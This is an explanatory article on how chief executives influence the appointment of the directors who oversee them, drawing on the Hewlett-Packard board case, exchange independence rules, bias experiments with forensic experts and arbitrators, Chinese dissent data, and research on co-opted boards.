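# Appointment of overseers by the executives they oversee

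## What does it mean for executives to choose their own overseers?

Most large organisations have overseers above the chief executive, such as a board of directors at a company, trustees at a charity or trust, or sometimes a special committee for safety. They have formal power to review executives, refuse their requests and, in many cases, remove them. In practice, the chief executive often helps choose them. Researchers on company boards have studied this problem for decades. It arose at the AI company OpenAI in November 2023, when most of the directors who had dismissed the chief executive lost their seats within days.

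Hewlett-Packard (HP), the computer maker, is an unusually well-documented case of an executive helping to choose his overseers. Leo Apotheker became chief executive in November 2010, and in January 2011 the board, which had the power to dismiss him, added five directors. Apotheker had sat on the four-person group that looked for candidates, as the chairman, Lane (2011), confirmed in a letter to shareholders. Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, objected to his part in the search, but shareholders approved all 13 nominees, as Lev-Ram reported in *Has HP finally moved past the Hurd scandal?* (2011).

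That September the board dismissed Apotheker after ten months in the job and replaced him with Meg Whitman, one of the five newcomers (Sarno, 2011, *Meg Whitman appointed chief executive of HP; Leo Apotheker ousted*). Helping to choose directors therefore did not protect Apotheker, but one dismissal cannot show whether a board picked by someone else would have acted differently or sooner. Overseers also defer to executives for reasons unrelated to who picked them, such as a lack of expertise, vetoes too drastic to use and fear of personal liability.

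### What a board does and how people join it

Many large US companies incorporate in Delaware, where the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* puts a corporation's business under the management or direction of its board. Directors rarely run the business day to day. Covington's *What Nominating Governance Committees Should Know About Recent SEC Rulemaking* (2024) repeats the textbook account, in which shareholders elect directors, directors hire and oversee managers, and managers run the operations. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders. Researchers use "monitoring" to mean the board's work of judging executives and acting on that judgment, for instance by cutting pay or dismissing the chief executive.

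Formally, authority runs from shareholders to directors to executives. A problem arises if executives help choose the directors who oversee them.

A sitting director, an executive, a large shareholder or a search firm hired by the company usually suggests candidates for the board. The nominating committee, a small group of directors, vets the candidates and recommends some of them to the full board, which approves a list. The company prints that list on its proxy card, the form shareholders use to vote without attending, and shareholders vote at the annual meeting. The nominating committee is often also responsible for choosing and replacing the chief executive. In Spencer Stuart's *Nominating/Governance Chair Survey 2025* (2025), 59% of the committee chairs who responded said their committee formally had this responsibility.

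Shareholders seldom see a rival list. In 2003, according to FindLaw, a shareholder with their own candidate could only pay to prepare and send out separate voting materials, propose the candidate at the annual meeting after most votes were already in, or write to the nominating committee, usually without effect. Many companies have since adopted "proxy access" policies, which let some shareholders put a candidate or two on the company's own card, and a newer card lets voters mix names from competing lists. A 2023 opinion piece in Fortune predicted that the new card would bring more dissidents onto boards and a painful period of adjustment. But a shareholder still has to start a contest, and if none does, the list has only as many names as there are seats.

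Business Insider's *3 Of HP's Board Members Barely Kept Their Jobs* reports that directors on such a list often win more than 90% of the votes, and that support between 80% and 89% counts as a condemnation. At HP's 2013 meeting, after a disastrous acquisition, one director got 54%, another 55% and the chairman 58%. All three kept their seats. The vote may still have had some effect, since Fortune's *What the HP board should do next* (2013) noted that within weeks the board had promised to recruit a new chair.

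Proposing candidates matters more than voting on them. Shareholders who vote on a finished list can at best embarrass or block a bad candidate, but they cannot install a better one. Whoever drew up the list has already chosen among everyone who might have served, usually without a public record of who was passed over. An executive can therefore keep a difficult person off the list without having to persuade shareholders.

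### Five stages, and an executive's influence at each

The five stages of an appointment are proposing, screening, electing, renewing and removing. Together they form the appointment channel, the route by which an overseer gets and keeps a seat. The chief executive of an ordinary listed company has no formal right to appoint directors, but can affect every stage.

**Proposing.** Since 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, has required companies to disclose what kind of person or firm recommended each new independent director. Ferri, Ou and Wang (2025), in *Searching for Directors*, read these disclosures for 2010 to 2019 and found a source for 5,590 newcomers. Search firms had recommended 42.0% of them, sitting independent directors 28.9%, the chief executive 14.7% and other executives 5.2%. Most of the rest came through agreements with shareholders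 or through deals such as mergers. (Some newcomers had more than one source.)

Executives therefore proposed about a fifth of the newcomers, and the true share is probably higher. Companies disclosed the source for only 26.9% of the 20,746 new directors in the full sample. Those that disclosed only some sources tended to leave out the source for newcomers who resembled a chief executive's picks, such as people with a direct connection to the chief executive. The SEC hardly enforced the rule; Ferri and colleagues found only about a dozen letters urging companies to comply. They also point out that a director whom the chief executive recommended may later recommend others, whom the disclosures then attribute to an independent director.

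Candidates found by search firms can also have ties to the chief executive. Of these candidates, 26% had a direct connection to the board, and in 70% of those cases the connection was to the chief executive. That is roughly 18% of all search-firm candidates. The same calculation gives a similar figure, about 21%, for candidates whom independent directors recommended.

The nominating committee vets candidates against criteria approved by the whole board, which usually includes the chief executive. *The Nominating Committee Process* (2014) reports interviews with 20 members of such committees at US public companies, 16 of them chairs. Many had professional or personal ties to the chief executive. The interviewees acknowledged that the chief executive still influenced nominations, though how much varied widely between companies. Nearly all the committees looked for "chemistry" and comfort, often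 with the stated aim of helping the board work well. Wanting this is reasonable in a group that has to make decisions together, but it also gives everyone a polite reason to pass over a candidate who seems likely to be difficult.

The dispute at HP was largely about whether the four-person group only proposed director candidates or also screened them. Lane argued that the group only collected names, much as a search firm would, and had no power to select anyone. He said the nominating committee then reviewed and approved every candidate, and that Apotheker could influence the group only through the merit of his arguments. This may well be an accurate account of formal powers, but the committee was choosing from a pool that Apotheker had helped to fill. Bloxham (2011), in *HP's board shakeup*, quotes Lane as saying that most of the names "were known to Leo or myself", and that the board's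 first priority was "to support Leo". In his letter, Lane also maintained that most if not all companies involve the chief executive in finding and vetting directors, and that the practice is good governance.

A board can often seat a director before shareholders vote. HP announced that its five new directors would take their seats on January 21, two months before the annual meeting, so shareholders were voting on people who were already serving. The company also campaigns for its own list of candidates. Lane's letter, for example, went out under HP's letterhead and urged shareholders to disregard the advice from ISS.

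Many directors face election every year, and the nominating committee oversees the decision whether to renominate them. It is helped by term limits, age limits and policies that require a director who fails to win a majority to offer to resign. According to PwC's *Serving on and chairing the nominating/governance committee*, effective committees weigh performance, future skill needs and "board dynamics". A chief executive who finds a director obstructive can raise any of these with the committee. If the committee agrees, it can replace the director without a dismissal by leaving their name off the next list of nominees.

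Shareholders can vote a director out, and an executive ordinarily cannot. But directors also resign or decline to stand again, often around a change of chief executive. Four HP directors left after Apotheker arrived, including the chair of the nominating committee. Bloxham compares this with earlier cases. Three directors left Morgan Stanley's board shortly after John Mack became chief executive, and all nine of Tyco's declined to stand again after Ed Breen took over. A scandal or a predecessor's failure can explain such departures without any pressure from the new executive. At HP, Lane, the chairman, said that the four had volunteered to go and told a newspaper that leading the board changes "was my job", which suggests that he had at least as much to do with the departures as Apotheker did.

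Conversations like these leave few records, so researchers often rely instead on co-option, the share of directors who joined after the current chief executive took office.

### What "independent" means in the exchange rules

All five of HP's newcomers were independent directors under the rules of the New York Stock Exchange, or NYSE. Lane made much of this, and on the rules as written there is no obvious reason to doubt it. The exchange requires most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, and to fill the nominating committee and the committee that evaluates and pays the chief executive with independent directors only. To count someone as independent, the board must first determine that the person has no material relationship with the company. Some ties rule a director out whatever the board thinks:

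- a job at the company within the last three years, or a close relative who was an executive officer there in that time;
- more than $120,000 in direct pay from the company in any twelve months of the last three years, apart from directors' fees and pensions for past service (a relative's pay as an executive officer counts too);
- certain current or recent links to the company's auditor;
- a post, within the last three years, as an executive officer of another firm while one of the company's present executives sat on that firm's pay committee (again, a close relative's post counts);
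- a current job at a firm whose yearly payments to or from the company exceeded $1 million or 2% of that firm's revenue, whichever is greater, in any of the last three years.

These tests mainly cover financial and employment ties, not who proposed the director. Friendship with the chief executive matters only if the board, which is judging its own members, decides that it amounts to a material relationship with the company. Even having served as interim chief executive does not disqualify a director.

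In *More on ISS/HP battle*, Posner cites a Bloomberg report that one of HP's new directors sat on a European board with Apotheker, and that at least three others had been customers of SAP, the software company where Apotheker had worked for two decades. The exchange's tests did not cover these ties because they were ties to Apotheker, formed at other companies, and the tests concern ties to HP.

Under the exchange's rules, executives cannot sit on the nominating committee, and the committee's charter should give it sole authority to hire and dismiss search firms. The rules do not stop a chief executive from suggesting names or meeting candidates. An independent appointment channel is a much stricter standard, under which executives do not propose, veto, renew or remove the people who oversee them. A company can satisfy every exchange rule without meeting that standard.

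### Companies with a controlling holder or a public purpose

The NYSE exempts controlled companies, in which one person, group or company holds more than 50% of the votes for directors, from some of its independence rules. A controlled company doesn't need a majority of independent directors or independent nominating and pay committees, as long as it discloses that it is using the exemption. It must still have an audit committee of independent directors. If the controlling holder is also the chief executive, they can elect the directors who oversee them.

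Two smaller exceptions affect who picks directors. A company that has just gone public has a year to make its nominating committee fully independent. And if a contract gives an outside party the right to name directors, those nominees don't have to go through the nominating committee. This second exception can let in management's friends as easily as directors chosen without management's influence.

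A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose in its charter and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Shareholders still elect the directors unless the company arranges otherwise. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its board members often choose their own successors, so when a nonprofit parent elects a company's directors, it also matters who chose the parent's board.

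## Why would an overseer hesitate to oppose the person who chose them?

An executive's role in choosing an overseer could affect the overseer's later decisions in four ways. The executive may pick someone who already agrees with them. The overseer may feel grateful for the seat, hope to keep it or get others, or not want to fall out with a friend. These look alike in the boardroom because the director votes with management in every case, but a company would need a different remedy for each. A single fixed term, for instance, would remove the hope of renewal but would not stop a chief executive from filling the board with like-minded people.

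### Four mechanisms

Puig (2016), in *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*, describes how each side in a dispute picks the arbitrator most inclined towards its case. Arbitrators are private judges who settle disputes outside the courts. A chief executive who proposes directors can likewise pick people inclined to agree with management. These directors may feel no pressure. They support management's plans because they think the plans are good, and they can honestly call themselves independent. Selection can also happen without any effort by the executive, if candidates who distrust the executive turn the seat down.

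An overseer may hesitate out of gratitude for the appointment. *Courtesy calls for reciprocity*, a paper on independent directors in China, describes directors who are loyal to an insider in return for their seats. This gratitude is owed to a particular person, so it should weaken when that person leaves, and it cannot arise if the overseer does not know who chose them.

A director who hopes for another term has to satisfy whoever controls renewal, even if someone else made the original appointment. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) points out that ambition can encourage either deference or opposition, because management influences whether a director keeps the seat, but other companies may want to recruit someone with a reputation for toughness. The paper cites Kaplan and Reishus's 1990 argument that boards retain directors largely for loyalty and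 appoint new ones largely for reputation. An ambitious director therefore has much more reason to defer while renewal is possible than afterwards.

A director can have social ties to an executive who had no part in the appointment. Jiang and colleagues counted a director as tied to management if the director and the chairman, chief executive or ultimate owner had served in the same military unit, graduated from the same university within three years of each other, worked for the same employer or come from the same city or province. Ties also form over years of meetings. Directors may face pressure from people other than the executive, too. *Network centrality and dissent voting by directors on boards* cites research on how corporate elites can punish directors who introduce conflict.

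The table sets out what to expect if each mechanism acts alone.

| Mechanism | The appointer leaves | No further term is possible | The overseer does not know who chose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Agreement continues, unless the successor wants something different | No change | No change |
| Gratitude | Deference weakens | No change | No deference |
| Hope of renewal or other posts | Deference shifts to whoever now controls renewal | Deference weakens, except towards people who could offer other posts | Deference continues towards whoever controls renewal |
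| Social ties | Deference weakens | Little change | Deference continues towards friends |

In practice the mechanisms overlap. HP's search in 2010 and 2011 drew mostly on people its chairman or chief executive already knew, and a search like that can favor people who are both their friends and likely to agree with them.

### How a successful chief executive gets a friendlier board

Sitting directors must have some reason to let a chief executive influence who fills a vacancy. In *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, Hermalin and Weisbach (1998) offer an explanation in which nobody behaves badly. In their model, a chief executive has influence over the board because they are hard to replace.

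In the model, nobody knows exactly how able a chief executive is when the board hires them. Profits depend partly on ability and partly on luck. After a good year the board raises its estimate of the chief executive's ability, though by less than the profits alone would suggest, because luck may explain some of them. After a bad year it lowers the estimate.

The board compares this estimate of the incumbent with what it could expect from a successor. If the incumbent looks worse, the board gains by replacing them. If the incumbent looks better, both the board and the incumbent know that a departure would hurt the company.

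When a board seat opens, the chief executive and the sitting directors bargain over who will fill it. Hermalin and Weisbach allow this bargaining to be implicit. Directors may avoid proposing someone who would annoy a successful chief executive, even without being asked. The chief executive wants directors who will monitor less, because close monitoring raises the risk of dismissal. The sitting directors want to keep the board independent, but they also want to keep a valuable chief executive, so they concede more when the chief executive looks more valuable.

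Once the vacancies on a board are filled, the new board decides how hard to look for further evidence about the chief executive, and a less independent board looks less hard. A board's independence tends to fall the longer the chief executive stays, because boards dismiss many of the chief executives whose results disappoint. Those who stay have mostly done well, so they have bargained over several board vacancies from a strong position.

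This example uses invented numbers and simpler arithmetic than the model's. Suppose a typical candidate for chief executive would bring the company $100 million a year in profit. True ability varies among candidates with a standard deviation of $10 million, and luck moves each year's profit with a standard deviation of $20 million. The usual formula for updating an estimate then gives *n* years of results a weight of *n*/(*n* + 4). Suppose a new chief executive earns $130 million in the first year, $30 million more than expected. The board gives that surprise a weight of one fifth and raises its estimate to $106 million. After four such years, the weight is one half and the estimate is $115 million.

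Suppose the board could run a thorough check that revealed the chief executive's true ability, and would appoint a typical successor if that ability was below $100 million.

| Years at $130 million | Estimated ability | Lead over a typical successor | Chance that the successor would do better | Expected gain next year from a thorough check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $0 | 50% | $4.0 million |
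| 1 | $106 million | $6 million | 25% | $1.3 million |
| 4 | $115 million | $15 million | 2% | $0.04 million |

After four years, the chief executive wants an old colleague to fill the vacant board seat. If appointing the colleague means the board never runs the check, the company loses about $40,000 in expected profit. But refusing might drive away the chief executive, who is worth $15 million a year more to the company than a successor, so the board has good reason to agree.

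This reasoning has three weak points. First, in the illustration, a chief executive of only average ability has about a one-in-fifteen chance of a first-year result of at least $130 million through luck, and would then gain the same bargaining power as a talented one. Second, the illustration keeps ability fixed, whereas a real business changes, and the old colleague may still be on the board when a thorough check has become valuable again. Third, the check concerns only competence. Four years of high profits are little evidence that a chief executive is candid with the board, or would stop a lucrative project that put other people at risk. An overseer whose job is to catch those problems has much less reason to relax after good results.

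The model also doesn't fit HP's case well. Apotheker helped look for directors within about two months of becoming chief executive, before he had any results there to bargain with. His influence probably came from custom or from the board's wish to support someone it had just hired.

If Hermalin and Weisbach are right, directors who join under a long-serving chief executive tend to be less willing to monitor than the people they replace. A friendly board would then be partly a sign of a successful chief executive, and it may also bring benefits of its own, such as franker discussion. Comparing companies with friendly boards to those with tough ones could therefore be misleading.

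### Who gets the vacant seat

The model treats independence as a single quantity and does not explain what makes one director less independent than another. Westphal and Zajac (1995), in *Who Shall Govern?*, studied a more observable factor, the demographic similarity between chief executives and new directors in characteristics such as age or education. New directors tended to resemble the chief executive when the chief executive had more power than the board, and the existing directors when the board had more power. Chief executives who were more similar to their boards tended to have more generous pay contracts.

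The first result is what we would expect from Hermalin and Weisbach's account of bargaining. The second suggests that directors who choose their own successors also favour people like themselves, so taking the choice away from the executive may only change whom the newcomers resemble.

The result on pay is harder to interpret. Directors who share a chief executive's background may value the same skills and honestly think the executive deserves more, which would be a selection effect. They may also like the executive more easily, or feel indebted to the executive for their seat. Westphal and Zajac's results do not show which explanation is right.

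### Experiments that remove selection

Researchers can separate loyalty from selection by randomly assigning people to an appointer. Because neither side picked the other, any remaining tendency to favour the appointer must have come from the assignment.

Murrie, Boccaccini, Guarnera and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, tested this question on forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who assess offenders for the courts. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the team offered free training in two standard tests of an offender's risk, which attracted 118 experts from 15 states. In return, the experts agreed to score case files for pay. Three weeks later, 108 came back, and each met a lawyer for about 15 minutes. He told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence, and he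 gave each group a pep talk suited to that side. In fact, all the experts were scoring the same old cases, and their fee of up to $400 came from a research grant. Only four of them guessed that the arrangement was not real.

Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave higher risk scores. On the Psychopathy Checklist, where a score of 30 or more usually indicates danger, the gap averaged about three points in each of the three main cases. The researchers also compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as if the two had met in court. In 29% of these pairs, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher. Ordinary scoring error would produce a gap that large in fewer than 3% of pairs. The second test, the Static-99, requires less judgment from the scorer and showed a smaller effect.

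Murrie and colleagues report effect sizes (*d*) of up to 0.85, where *d* is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, then at a *d* of 0.85 a randomly picked prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly picked defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

Murrie told the Association for Psychological Science that some experts did not show the bias (*Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*). Few of those who did seem to have noticed it. *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014) describes follow-up surveys in which experts knew about the problem in general but often had a "blind spot" about themselves. A director's sincere assurance of independence may therefore be weak evidence.

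Selection cannot explain these results, but gratitude is only one of the remaining explanations. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) lists several possible causes of this kind of bias, including a sense of being on a team, a tendency to notice evidence that suits one's own side, and financial dependence. Murrie and colleagues' experiment combined all of them, because the experts had met a friendly lawyer, heard one side's view of the case and expected money from that side.

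Selection may still matter outside the experiment. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty whose requests they would accept in capital cases. Most (68%) would work for either side or the court, and 20% would refuse everyone. Another 9% would work for the defence, or for the defence and the court, but not for the prosecution. None would work for the prosecution while refusing the defence. On a nine-point scale of support for the death penalty, the defence-leaning group averaged 2.0, compared with 3.3 among those willing to work for anyone. That group had only 18 members, so the exact figures are uncertain, but some experts do choose which side they will work for according to their opinions, before anyone hires them. Working for that side may then move their opinions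 further towards it.

Later experiments have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert gave 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany an ambiguous case of suspected child abuse, with a randomly assigned letter saying that the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court had retained them. Their ratings of the allegation's credibility did not differ significantly between groups, but the evidence they called most compelling differed slightly. On a scale from −1 (all favouring the defence) to +1 (all favouring the alleged victim), participants retained by the defence scored 0.19 lower than those retained by the alleged victim's lawyer. Two earlier teams had used the same letters to try to induce bias towards the retaining side, and only one succeeded.

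These weaker results come from experiments with weaker treatments. Otzipka and Volbert's participants worked online for a voucher worth a few euros, and more than half were students, whereas Murrie and colleagues' experts met a lawyer and believed they were being paid to work on a real case. The effect plausibly grows with the strength of the relationship, although no one has shown this by varying the relationship within a single experiment.

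In *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, Puig and Strezhnev (2017) tested arbitrators, who are supposed to be neutral even though each side in a dispute usually appoints one. The researchers described a hypothetical dispute and asked how the parties should divide the costs of the arbitration. They randomly told some participants that one party had appointed them, and others that the appointment was blind, so they did not know which party had chosen them. Puig reports that, among 266 participants, being appointed by a party made people roughly 20 percentage points more likely to shift costs to the other side.

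These respondents had received no favour from the imaginary party and could expect no further work from it, so real gratitude or ambition is unlikely to be the cause. Thinking of themselves as one side's appointees may have been enough, or they may have carried over a professional habit from actual cases.

*Reconceptualizing the party-appointed arbitrator and the meaning of impartiality* (2023), a law journal article, calls most of the empirical claims about biased arbitrators deeply flawed. This criticism is fair for studies of past disputes, because the parties chose their arbitrators. Random assignment removes that problem, but a survey answer about costs is still very different from a real award that three arbitrators must agree on.

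### How far experts and arbitrators resemble directors

Forensic experts, arbitrators and directors all have a professional duty to use their own judgment, and all may owe their position to someone with a stake in the result. Their decisions also leave room for discretion. In Murrie and colleagues' experiment, the bias was larger on the test that left more to judgment, and Puig and Strezhnev's question about costs had no single right answer. Directors need at least as much judgment to decide whether a chief executive is good enough to keep, or has told the board enough about a risky plan.

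A director also has a much longer relationship with the chief executive than the forensic experts had with the lawyer, a stranger they met for 15 minutes. The director may work with the executive for years, draw fees throughout and rely on the executive's staff for most of what they know about the company. These are reasons to expect a stronger effect on directors.

Other differences could make directors more willing than the participants to oppose their appointers. The experiments named a single appointer, but so many people help choose a director that the appointer is often hard to identify. A director who has several people to thank may feel less bound to any of them. Directors also have legal duties, and a scandal can damage their reputations, whereas a wrong answer had little or no consequence for the participants.

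Courts and arbitrations have another safeguard that boards usually lack: the other side brings its own expert or appoints its own arbitrator, so biases can partly offset each other. If a chief executive has influenced most of a board's appointments, the directors are all biased in the same direction. But directors decide as a group, and one stubborn colleague may change the discussion. Puig acknowledges that the experiments, which measured individual judgments, cannot show what happens when a whole tribunal decides.

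The experiments make it plausible that being chosen affects a director's judgment, but they give no usable estimate of how much.

### Chinese directors after their appointer has left

Directors' votes are usually secret, but since 2004 Chinese regulators have required listed companies to disclose how independent directors vote. In *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, Ma and Khanna (2016) used these disclosures to study when independent directors publicly dissented, focusing on their ties to the board chair, who is central to the board's hierarchy in China. Directors were more likely to dissent after the chair who had appointed them had left, and in the last 60 days before either they or the chair departed.

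In the 2013 working paper, Ma and Khanna found that 27% of all dissent came in these final windows, which made up only 4% of directors' average tenure. On those figures, directors dissented at roughly nine times their usual rate in the final weeks. Even then, their objections tended to be mild, and they rarely criticized management openly.

Selection alone does not easily explain the change after a chair leaves. A director whom the old chair picked for tending to trust management should still trust it under the new chair. Ma and Khanna take their results as support for reciprocity, in which directors feel indebted for the seat and give support in return. Losing a friend on the board would have much the same effect, and the working paper describes the pattern as a breakdown of social ties.

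Selection could still play a part if the old chair chose directors who liked one particular strategy, since they might well object when a new chair dropped it. Another possibility is that trouble at the company both drove out the chair and gave directors more to object to.

The surge in dissent during directors' final 60 days is even harder to interpret. Directors who are about to leave have no renewal to lose and may want to put their objections on record. But the dissent may also cause the departure. Jiang and colleagues note that directors who dissent sometimes lose their seats before their terms end, and an objection that led to a director losing the seat within 60 days would count toward the surge.

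Better evidence that the hope of renewal discourages dissent comes from China, where independent directors serve three-year terms and can serve only two at the same company. Jiang and colleagues collected 859 proposals from 2004 to 2012 on which at least one independent director had abstained or voted against. They compared directors voting on the same proposal, so the company, board and issue were identical. First-term directors, who could still be reappointed, were less likely to dissent than second-term directors.

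Second-term directors also know the company better, which might make them more confident critics. But their first renewal should have removed some of the most difficult directors. If so, the comparison understates how much the hope of renewal holds directors back.

Only 5.9% of independent directors dissented even once in those nine years, and most of the disputed proposals had a single dissenter. The other 94% were not necessarily afraid to object. Nearly all proposals came from management or controlling shareholders, and managers who expect opposition may never put a doubtful plan to a vote. Some boards may have settled their disagreements beforehand, and some directors probably saw nothing wrong.

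These findings may not fully apply to a US chief executive. In the Chinese companies, the appointer was often a board chair or a large shareholder, frequently the state. In a 2013 summary of their research, Khanna and Ma warn that it is difficult to generalise from China, partly because the Communist Party regularly moves the chairs of state-owned companies from one board to another. A director who opposes one chair may meet that person again on another board. In Italy and Israel, some directors need the support of minority shareholders, so researchers can test more directly whether the way directors are appointed matters.

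The two Chinese studies also disagree about how dissent affects a director's career. Ma and Khanna's working paper found that dissenters were more likely to leave the market for directorships, at an estimated cost of more than 10% of their annual income. Jiang and colleagues found that dissenters went on to gain more seats at other companies and were less likely to be penalized by regulators. Differences in the data may explain some of the conflict. Jiang and colleagues used binding votes by individual directors. They say Ma and Khanna relied on joint statements of opinion that cannot be traced to individuals, but Ma and Khanna describe their data as covering individual directors. Jiang and colleagues' result is somewhat more persuasive because they compared dissenters with colleagues on the same board, so a company's troubles would not hurt one group's careers more than the other's.

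## Do boards chosen under a chief executive monitor that executive less?

US companies rarely disclose how individual directors vote, so researchers studying them look at the whole board's decisions, such as those on dismissals and pay. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) examines whether boards monitor less when more of their members joined after the current chief executive took office.

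Boards with many independent directors should be tougher on management, but earlier studies had found only weak and mixed links between independence and company performance. Coles and colleagues suspected that many directors who pass the independence tests are still loyal to a chief executive who helped choose them. They counted every director who joined after the current chief executive took office as co-opted, without checking who had proposed that director.

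### Three ways to measure a board

The basic measure is a simple share:

*Co-option = number of co-opted directors ÷ number of directors on the board*

Coles and colleagues also calculated a version that gives more weight to directors who have served longer, because a co-opted director may gain influence, or grow closer to the chief executive, over time:

*Tenure-weighted co-option = summed tenure of co-opted directors ÷ summed tenure of all directors*

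Another measure counts only the independent directors who were there first:

*Non-co-opted independence = independent directors who joined before the chief executive took office ÷ number of directors on the board*

A board of ten might include a chief executive who has served on it for four years, five directors who joined later and have served 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3 years (10 in total), and four who joined earlier and have served 6, 8, 10 and 12 years (36 in total). Co-option is 5/10, or 0.5. Total tenure, including the chief executive's, is 50 years, so tenure-weighted co-option is 10/50, or 0.2. If the director with 12 years retires and is replaced by a new director, co-option rises at once to 0.6, while tenure-weighted co-option rises only to 10/38, or about 0.26.

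This calculation counts the chief executive as one of the ten directors but not as co-opted. Coles and colleagues define board size as the total number of directors, which is consistent with including the chief executive, but they do not state whether they classify the chief executive as co-opted. They do say that co-option can reach 1, which on this board would require either counting the chief executive as co-opted or excluding the chief executive from the calculation. The two original figures would become 0.6 and 0.28 under the first method, or 0.56 and 0.22 under the second. The choice matters little when comparing a company with itself over time, because it shifts most years' figures by a similar amount.

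If four of the five later directors and three of the four earlier ones pass the usual independence tests, conventional independence is 0.7 but non-co-opted independence is only 0.3. An investor who checks the first number would see a comfortable independent majority, although four of those seven independent directors joined under the chief executive they oversee.

Co-option can rise quickly. In early 2011, within months of Apotheker becoming HP's chief executive, at least five of the 13 board nominees had joined after him, so co-option was about 0.38.

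### Dismissal, pay and investment

The study covers US companies in the S&P 500 and its sister indexes of medium-sized and small companies from 1996 to 2010. It has 18,987 observations, each covering one company for one year, or roughly 1,270 companies a year. Coles and colleagues do not give the number of different companies. The average board had between nine and ten directors, of whom 69% were independent. Average co-option was 0.47, so nearly half the directors had joined under the current chief executive. Average tenure-weighted co-option was 0.31.

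Companies with highly co-opted boards may differ from others in many ways, so Coles and colleagues mainly compared each company with itself in other years. They adjusted for events that affected all companies in a given year, the chief executive's years in office, the share of independent directors, and other features that varied with the outcome they were studying.

The table gives their main estimates. The number in brackets is the estimate divided by its standard error. Chance alone would rarely produce a value above about 2 or below about -2. One standard deviation of co-option is 0.32, or about three seats on a board of ten.

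| Outcome | Estimate for co-option | What one standard deviation more co-option goes with |
|---|---|---|
| Link between share returns and forced departure | 2.021 (3.4) | A link about two-thirds weaker |
| Chief executive's annual pay (logarithm) | 0.223 (3.9) | 7% more pay, or about $345,000 |
| Chief executive's gain when the share price rises 1%, in thousands of dollars | −296 (−1.6) | A gain 12% smaller, though chance could explain it |
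| Capital spending as a share of assets | 0.005 (2.5) | 3% more spending |

**Dismissal.** Companies often describe dismissals as resignations, so Coles and colleagues counted every chief executive who left before the age of 60 as forced out. This rule wrongly counts a 58-year-old who leaves for a better job and misses a 61-year-old whom the board fires. By this definition, 2.5% of chief executives were forced out in an average year.

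A board that monitors well should respond to bad results, and forced departures are more common after a company's shares have done badly. By the study's estimates, when co-option is average, a forced departure is about 50% more likely if the shares trail the market by 30 percentage points than if they match it. When co-option is one standard deviation higher, the same poor return raises the chance by only about 15%, and on a fully co-opted board by about 3%.

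The estimates do not quite support the conclusion that co-opted boards keep chief executives whom other boards would fire. *Co-Opted Boards (Digest Summary)* (Pokharel, 2015), a summary for investment professionals, describes the finding in roughly that way. But the regression also has a separate term for co-option itself, with a positive coefficient of 3.817. Taking both terms together, more co-option would lower the chance of a forced departure only if the shares trailed the market by about 189 percentage points, which is practically impossible. At any realistic return, the model links more co-option with more departures before age 60.

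Part of the reason may be that co-option tends to rise while a chief executive is in office, and a departure always comes at the end, when co-option is likely to be near its peak. The adjustment for years in office assumes a straight-line relationship, so it may not remove this pattern. The comparison also leaves out companies that never had a forced departure, which cuts the sample to 2,152 company-years. However, Coles and colleagues got very similar results from a much larger sample when they compared companies within industries.

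When more of a board's directors joined after the chief executive took office, the chief executive's departure depends less on how the company's shares have performed. Weak monitoring would produce that pattern, but so would a higher proportion of departures unrelated to the board, such as moves to other jobs.

The evidence on pay is easier to interpret. On a ten-person board, each additional co-opted director goes with about 2% more pay for the chief executive, or around $110,000 a year at the sample's average of $4.9 million. A fully co-opted board goes with pay between a fifth and a quarter higher than a board with no co-opted directors. The regression adjusts for share returns and profits, so better results in the same year do not explain the difference. The tenure-weighted measure gives a smaller estimate, 0.133, which is only just distinguishable from chance.

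A board might reasonably pay a chief executive more if it ties more of the executive's wealth to the share price, because the executive then bears more risk and may ask to be compensated for it. Coles and colleagues tested this by calculating how much each chief executive's shares and options would gain if the share price rose by 1%. The average gain was $789,000. More co-option went with a smaller gain, if anything, though chance could explain the association in most versions of the estimate. This result is poor evidence that co-opted boards loosen the link between pay and performance, but it does count against the idea that they pay more because they impose more risk.

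Chief executives may prefer to run larger companies, which bring status and higher pay, so a lenient board might approve more spending. The average company spent 5.2% of its assets a year on buildings, equipment and other capital projects, and moving from no co-opted directors to a fully co-opted board was associated with an increase of about half a percentage point. Coles and colleagues found this increase when they compared each company with itself, but not when they compared companies within the same industry and year. They also acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the extra investment hurt shareholders. They cite Pan and others, who found that investors reacted worse to acquisitions the longer a chief executive had been in office, and connected this to the chief executive's control of the board.

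### Why conventional independence predicts so little

Each of these regressions also included the ordinary share of independent directors, which usually explained less than co-option did. It had no detectable effect on the link between returns and dismissal. More independent boards paid the chief executive slightly more, if anything, which is the opposite of what we would expect if independent directors were tough. Firms with more independent boards also invested slightly less, and the link between their chief executives' wealth and the share price was clearly weaker. Co-option had no reliable effect on that link. Coles and colleagues suggest that an independent board may have less need for financial incentives because it can watch the chief executive directly.

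To find out why independence did so poorly, they split directors by both independence and joining date, and reran the regressions with one group at a time.

| Outcome | Independent, joined later | Not independent, joined later | Independent, joined earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between share returns and forced departure | 3.138 (3.7) | 2.306 (2.7) | −2.899 (−3.4) |
| Chief executive's annual pay (logarithm) | 0.262 (3.9) | 0.130 (1.1) | −0.210 (−3.2) |
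| Gain when the share price rises 1%, in thousands of dollars | −500 (−2.3) | 351 (1.1) | 359 (1.9) |
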